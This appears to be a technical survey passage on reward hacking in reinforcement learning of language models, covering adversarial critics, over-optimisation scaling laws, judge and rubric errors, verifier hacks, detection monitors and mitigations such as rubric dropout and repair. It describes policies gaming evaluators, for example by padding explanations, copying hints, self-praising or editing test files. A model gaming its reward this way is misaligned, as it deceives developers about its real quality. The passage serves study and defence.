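A rubric written before training stays the same while the policy changes, so the policy can learn to satisfy it without improving. *RLAC* (2025) trains a critic along with the policy. The policy generates a response, the critic identifies one requirement that the response will probably fail, and an external validator checks whether the response meets it. If the response fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed.

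The idea rests on a simple identity. A response is fully correct if it meets every requirement, which is the same as meeting the one it is most likely to fail. Training therefore aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(y, c)\bigr],$$

where the policy $\pi$ writes response $y$, the critic $\kappa$ picks requirement $c$, and $v$ is 1 if the validator finds that $y$ meets $c$. The researchers updated both models with DPO, using responses or criticisms that earned 1 as the preferred ones, but GRPO would also work.

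The share of correct facts in an 8-billion-parameter model's eight-sentence biographies rose from 65.3 to 88.9 per cent. When every fact was checked, the share reached 86.7 per cent, and this took 5.7 times as many checks. With a fixed reward model, it reached only 72.3 per cent.

On programming problems, RLAC's average score was 53.2 with one starting model and 56.6 with another, compared with 52.3 and 55.9 for training on full test suites. It ran 97.5 per cent fewer tests, partly because it used 2,000 training problems instead of about 22,000. The rest of the reduction came from targeting the tests, which cut the number run per problem from 357 to roughly 96.

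The critic has to keep learning, as experiments with a frozen critic showed. Over three rounds on programming problems, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39 per cent. On biographies, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a frozen critic got a slightly higher share of its facts right than one with the trained critic (82.5 per cent, compared with 81.7), but partly because it wrote less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic.

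The validator matters even more. Replacing its verdicts with random ones lowered the share of correct facts to 60.7 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9. An adaptive critic can find the policy's weak points, but training still needs a reliable check of whether they are real.

RLAC's experiments used single responses. *ExecCritic* (2026) applies a related idea to coding agents by training a model to write tests. A test gets no reward unless it fails on the faulty code and passes on the reference fix. If it does both, its reward rises with its balanced accuracy on a set of candidate patches. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, or $(1 + J)/2$, where $J$ is Youden's index, so a test that accepts or rejects every patch scores only 0.5. The candidate patches have to come from recent versions of the policy if the tests are to keep up with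 it during training.

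## Over-optimisation and how to detect and limit it

Over-optimisation can go much further in reinforcement learning than in choosing among candidates, because each update starts from a policy that already scores slightly higher on the evaluator.

### The 2023 scaling laws

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained "proxy" reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point $\pi_0$ as

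$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right].$$

The change in gold score followed a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

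For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on the number of candidates:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With 16 candidates the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so $d$ is about 1.35. Doubling the divergence takes about 106 candidates. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the gold score would peak at about 147 candidates, and 16 would already give 90 per cent of the largest possible gain. Reinforcement learning lacks this practical limit, because further training steps can keep increasing $d$.

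*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports in its first version that reinforcement learning needs more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it, so divergences from the two methods are not comparable.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

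### Judge error and rubric gaps

A falling gold score doesn't show what the policy has learned to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, Scale AI, May 2026) separates two causes: judges that misapply a rubric and rubrics that leave things out. The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric.

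Each training run used one LLM judge to supply the reward. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics but did not affect training. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria before training. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 per cent in both subjects.

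Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With $w_k$ as the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k},$$

summed over all test questions. Suppose the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 2. The exploitation rate is then 2/6, or 33 per cent. A criterion that even one panel member accepts does not count as exploited, so the rate is probably an underestimate.

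| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed within 15–21% | stayed within 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine.

These percentages cover only newly credited criteria, so they do not mean that most of the reward was false. Some of the new credits come from verdicts that flip back and forth by chance. As real improvement slows, these flips make up a larger share of new credits, which could raise the percentages even if the policy learned no new exploits.

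Chance flips cannot explain the whole result, though, because quality also fell on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, at 0.316. Each result comes from a single training run.

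The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36 per cent of cases, the judge marked a criterion with several requirements as met when the response met only some of them. In 35 per cent, it gave the response credit for something left unstated. In the rest, it accepted a related concept or a mention of the general topic as enough. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a criterion such as "names the drug and its dose" into two would be an easy way to prevent some of them.

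Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly could reward a worse answer if the rubric left something out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent without it. On a seven-point scale, the panel rated the trained model 1.07 points higher on completeness but 0.85 points lower on factual correctness and 2.91 points lower on conciseness.

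One likely reason is that 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. It is easier to list what an answer should include than every false or irrelevant statement it should leave out. After training, responses met 42.5 per cent of the criteria about what to include, up from 27.6 per cent, but a slightly smaller share of those about avoiding errors and other faults.

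HealthBench scores rose in the same run, even though the judges preferred the untrained model. HealthBench probably shares the training rubrics' blind spot, because it also puts 76 per cent of its weight on things an answer should contain.

A developer can detect judge error by having better judges grade the same responses with the same rubric, and can separately find gaps in the rubric by having those same judges compare responses with and without it. The stronger judge also cut the decline in overall quality by more than half in both subjects, but did not eliminate the decline.

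### Whether training spreads existing errors

How common a shortcut is before training can determine whether quality rises or falls. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed a pass/fail verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If a share $p$ of answers pass and a share $q$ of those are hacks, the share of correct answers is

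$$p_G = p\,(1-q).$$

Suppose half the answers pass the verifier at first and 30 per cent of those are hacks, so 35 per cent of all answers are correct. Training then raises the pass rate to 90 per cent. At that same pass rate, the share of correct answers rises to 45 per cent if half of the passing answers are hacks, but falls to 27 per cent if 70 per cent of them are.

The simplest case is a policy that chooses between one correct answer, one hack and one answer that the verifier rejects, with a separate adjustable parameter for each. Following the gradient of the expected reward, the hack's parameter gains on the correct answer's at the rate

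$$(\pi_H - \pi_G)(1-p),$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_G$ are the probabilities of the hack and the correct answer. Whichever of the two is more common at the start therefore pulls further ahead.

A language model uses the same weights for all its answers, which moves this tipping point. The general condition for the hacked share to grow is

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

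Here $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected answers. The second term always favours hacks, and more strongly when they are already common. The first term can counteract this effect, or add to it if learning to answer correctly also makes hacks more likely.

In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose when hacks initially made up 10 per cent of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30 per cent, and fell throughout when they made up half.

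They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. They first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct and hacked answers, plus some rejected ones, then trained it with GRPO. After this training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

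Naturally faulty tests did much less harm in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks. The reward came either from the tasks' original tests, about three per task, or from roughly 100 stricter tests per task. Each set of tests was used in five training runs of 400 steps.

On held-out tasks, the model trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with an upper 95 per cent bound of 0.75 points. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points without a matching gain or loss in ability. They accepted wrong programs from the first steps, and the share of such programs did not grow, even when Zhang doubled the number of training steps. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have selected from existing errors rather than taught the model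 new ways to exploit the tests.

An audit before training also predicted where the weak tests would accept wrong programs. Zhang took 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. Across tasks, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of wrongly accepted code rewarded during training. However, a detailed review confirmed only 48 per cent of that code as wrong, so the stricter tests are imperfect too.

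The two studies' results may differ because one shortcut applied more widely than the other. Copying the hint worked on every prompt, so rewarding it on one prompt made it more likely on all of them. An incorrect program that passes one task's weak tests is of little use on another task. A general shortcut, such as editing the test files, is probably the greater danger for coding agents.

### Which errors a policy exploits

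Whether an evaluator scores too high or too low also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an agent's request based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model has to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that mattered) and recall (how much of a complete reason the explanation cites).

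The researchers trained the model for 150 steps with either the exact reward or a faulty version of it. The true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training runs.

| Evaluator used for training | Its own score at the end of training | True score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact, but with one rule missing | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
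| LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Ignores precision | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last two evaluators overrate explanations that cite too many features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one run with the last evaluator, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other run, that evaluator gave a score of 0.940 on held-out tasks, while the true score was 0.667. The evaluator that checked only the decision caused a different failure. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps had no reward differences to learn from.

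Random errors did almost as much harm as the optimistic evaluators, but a developer would have noticed the problem from the low reported score. With an optimistic evaluator, the reported results are near-perfect while the explanations get worse. The evaluator with a missing rule also gave misleadingly low scores, but it ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and GRPO depends mostly on that ranking.

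Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict the damage before training. Let $s$ be the chance that an evaluator prefers the worse of two explanations, and $u$ the share of training steps with differences in reward. The loss in true score compared with exact training was roughly

$$\text{damage} \approx b\,s\,u,$$

with $b = 1.81$ for evaluators that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low. Repeating the experiments with different software and models confirmed that optimistic evaluators were worse, but not the size of the effect. Damage from the sufficiency evaluator was 0.218 in the original experiment and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten repeats. Such an audit can identify a dangerous evaluator but cannot predict how much harm it will do.

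In their June 2026 experiments with planted biases, Wang, Hao and colleagues added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, and also recorded the unaltered score. In the six settings where the policy exploited the bias, hacking began between step 68 (blessing phrases in medical answers) and step 478 (self-praise in instruction-following). It tended to begin sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. A likely explanation is that rewarding the good answers also reinforced the feature.

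The self-praise bias did the most harm on HealthBench. The untrained model scored 42.8. Training raised the score to 47.4 with the unaltered judge but lowered it to 36.1 with the biased judge.

### Why the training judge stops being independent

A judge's score is useful evidence of quality as long as the policy has not been selected for behaviour that the judge overrates. Training against the judge selects for such behaviour, because each update makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether the behaviour is good or the judge is wrong. The judge's error rates measured before training no longer apply, and a high score may show only that the policy has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

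A held-out evaluator, which never affects training, avoids this direct pressure. It should come from a different model family or, better, use different evidence, such as the final state of the environment. Its errors may still overlap with the training judge's. Suppose training raises the training judge's score by 2 points, of which 1.2 are real improvement and 0.8 are error. If the two judges' errors have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, the held-out score rises by about 1.6 points, 0.4 more than the real improvement.

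In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments, preferences shared by the training judge and the evaluation judge may have hidden the damage done by training. Training with the self-praise bias lowered one model's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 31.7 to 23.7. But its score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark scored by an LLM, rose from 10.3 to 10.5.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out judge. The held-out judge cost at least 20 times as much per token, so they used it only every 20 steps. When they trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, the model's score from the held-out judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72 per cent.

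The gap between the training judge's score and a held-out judge's score is hard to interpret, because one judge may simply be stricter. A rising training score alongside a falling held-out score is much better evidence of over-optimisation, since a constant difference in strictness cannot make the scores move in opposite directions. However, the held-out judge's errors could also change as the policy changes.

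A held-out evaluator gradually loses its independence if developers keep acting on its scores. Using it to pick the best of 30 checkpoints slightly favours those that benefit from its errors. Rewriting a rubric until the evaluator's score improves, as in the judge-driven prompt loops described earlier, has a stronger effect of the same kind. It therefore makes sense to use one evaluator to monitor training and save another for the final check.

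### Warning signs without a second judge

The self-internalisation gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues introduced, needs no outside judge. The policy first answers each test question with the rubric in its prompt. It then computes the probability of each answer with and without the rubric. Writing $\ell$ for the average log-probability per token of an answer $y$ to question $x$ with rubric $C$, the gap is

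$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\bigl[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\bigr].$$

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to answer the same way without the rubric as it does with it. For example, if the average log-probability of a token is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. Mahmoud and colleagues used ten answers to each of 300 questions.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of training, so it did not reveal that peak.

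This makes the gap a useful signal for when to stop training, but it detects only judge error. The gap compares the policy's normal answers with the policy's own reading of the rubric, so it can't detect problems the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the untrained model.

Training logs can also give warning of over-optimisation. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that sees only the prompts, rubrics, responses and scores from each step. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut the model may be using, measures how often that shortcut appears and estimates when it began to spread. Over six runs, the best version's estimates of when hacking began differed from the reference points by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that checked each step separately detected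 nothing in three of the runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

Neither method can guarantee detection. Moya and colleagues proved that it is impossible to tell from the training record alone whether accepted answers are wrong. For a given verifier and set of accepted answers, the record is identical whether all the answers are correct or some are hacks. Any reliable method therefore needs outside information about correctness. An LLM that reads the logs adds some of this information from its background knowledge of the task, but that knowledge may be wrong.

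### Human spot checks

People can supply the missing information by checking accepted runs. Detecting a trend requires a fresh sample at each checkpoint. If they check 50 runs each time, a rise in the share of hacked runs from 10 to 30 per cent would be about 2.6 standard errors, which is usually enough to notice.

A random sample of runs gives an unbiased estimate of the share that hack the reward, but new hacks are easier to find among the highest-scoring runs. For agents, the checker should inspect the files, commands and final state as well as the closing message. Most of the evidence on over-optimisation in this section comes from single responses, and a long run has more places where a shortcut can go unnoticed.

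Moya and colleagues also used correctness labels to change the training itself. Their method finds the change in weights that would make the answers labelled as hacks less likely, then removes the part that would slow the growth in the acceptance rate. If $g$ is the gradient of the acceptance rate and $h$ the gradient of the probability of the labelled hacks, the correction is

$$-\lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right),$$

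where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Because the acceptance rate grows as fast as before and the verifier accepts every correct answer, any probability that hacks lose goes to correct answers.

In the digit task, checking every accepted answer raised final correctness from 2.2 to 97.2 per cent, and checking a quarter of them raised it to 95.2 per cent. Partial checking probably worked so well because nearly all the hacks used the same trick and the labels were perfect. Real hacks are likely to be more varied, and people will miss some of them.

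### Stopping early and limiting policy change

Early stopping is often the most effective remedy for over-optimisation if held-out evaluation can locate the peak in performance. When Yang, Guo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, its held-out score peaked at 67.5 per cent around step 200 but averaged only 50.4 per cent between steps 400 and 600. Keeping the peak checkpoint would have preserved about 17 points. The highest of many noisy scores is somewhat inflated, so a developer should retest that checkpoint on fresh tasks.

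Stopping early does not remove bad behaviour the policy has already learned, and it prevents any real improvement that might have come later. A developer can also repair the evaluator and continue from the best checkpoint.

Another option is to subtract a penalty of $\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ from the expected reward, which limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. As with exponential weights, the best policy then multiplies each run's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. With a pass/fail reward, hacks and correct runs of the same task get the same factor, so in theory the penalty can stop the hacked share of accepted runs from growing but cannot reduce it. If the evaluator scores hacks higher than correct runs, that share still rises.

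Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty may still help by slowing training, which gives a developer more time to notice a problem, but early stopping can achieve much the same effect.

### Rubric dropout, repair and updating

Under a fixed rubric, a shortcut that satisfies one criterion pays off at every step. Rubric Dropout randomly leaves out some of the criteria at each training step. If $m_k$ is 1 for the criteria that stay and 0 for the rest, and $s_k$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $k$, the reward is

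$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

All responses to a question within a step are scored on the same selection of criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Yang, Guo and colleagues got the best results by dropping 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria. The table below gives the 8-billion-parameter model's held-out scores.

| Questions | Criteria dropped | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
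|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | about half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | none | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | about half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. This is unsurprising, because a shortcut still earns reward on average and dropout only makes that reward less consistent. Later science scores with dropout were also about 10 points below the peak without it, so dropout does not replace early stopping.

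Near-duplicate criteria also weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of dropping out, all three drop out only 12.5 per cent of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to 50 per cent, and this grouping further improved the held-out scores.

Dropout cannot add a requirement that is missing from the rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested for such gaps with tasks that require a conclusion the evidence does not support. One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. The generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0 per cent. An attacking model that gave this answer scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

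A rubric counted as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Attacks succeeded on 8 to 26 per cent of 150 tasks, depending on which of 11 models wrote the rubrics. On a harder set of 45 tasks, rubrics based on a full statement of what an honest answer may claim were never exploited. But the measured rates depend heavily on who checks the answers. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the rate ranged from 33 to 76 per cent when only the set-up for identifying dishonest answers changed.

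Developers can repair some gaps before training. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, introduced, alternates between attack and repair for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacking model writes a flawed answer that gets full marks from the current rubric.
2. A separate judge confirms that the flaw seriously lowers the answer's quality.
3. Another model revises the rubric.
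4. The revision stands only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria remain intact.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics written directly by the same model and 74.0 per cent for the best earlier method. Accuracy was only 71.7 per cent when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing out an actual flawed answer. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. This is only indirect evidence of less hacking, since the comparisons used final scores and did not track exploitation during training.

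Repairing rubrics before training can't prevent every exploit, because the policy keeps changing. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore updates the rubrics during training. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring response to a question with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the response has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a new one that prohibits the exploit. Otherwise, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns that into a more precise criterion.

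In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric asked only whether the output was a script. The policy returned Python code. CARE added a criterion requiring a broadcast script. Breaking such a criterion sets the whole reward to zero, so the policy cannot make up for it elsewhere:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_{k \in V} s_k,$$

where $V$ is the set of criteria added to prohibit tricks.

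With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate against the GPT-4.1 answers peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate was still rising at step 300 and reached 47 per cent. This measure may favour CARE because the same GPT-4.1 answers guided training. However, CARE also did best on three other benchmarks, and a model from another company judged the answers for the win rate.

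CARE depended on its reference answers. People agreed with 99.1 per cent of its decisions about hacking when its judge had a reference answer but only 67.1 per cent when it had none. A frontier model checking the same decisions agreed with 95.2 and 65.3 per cent respectively. When Li, Song and colleagues tested the repair step alone without references, the trained model did worse than one trained with a fixed rubric on two of the three benchmarks. A wrong veto is harmful because it gives a good answer no reward. For coding agents, the human fix that comes with many training tasks could serve as the reference, if the judge also accepts other valid solutions.
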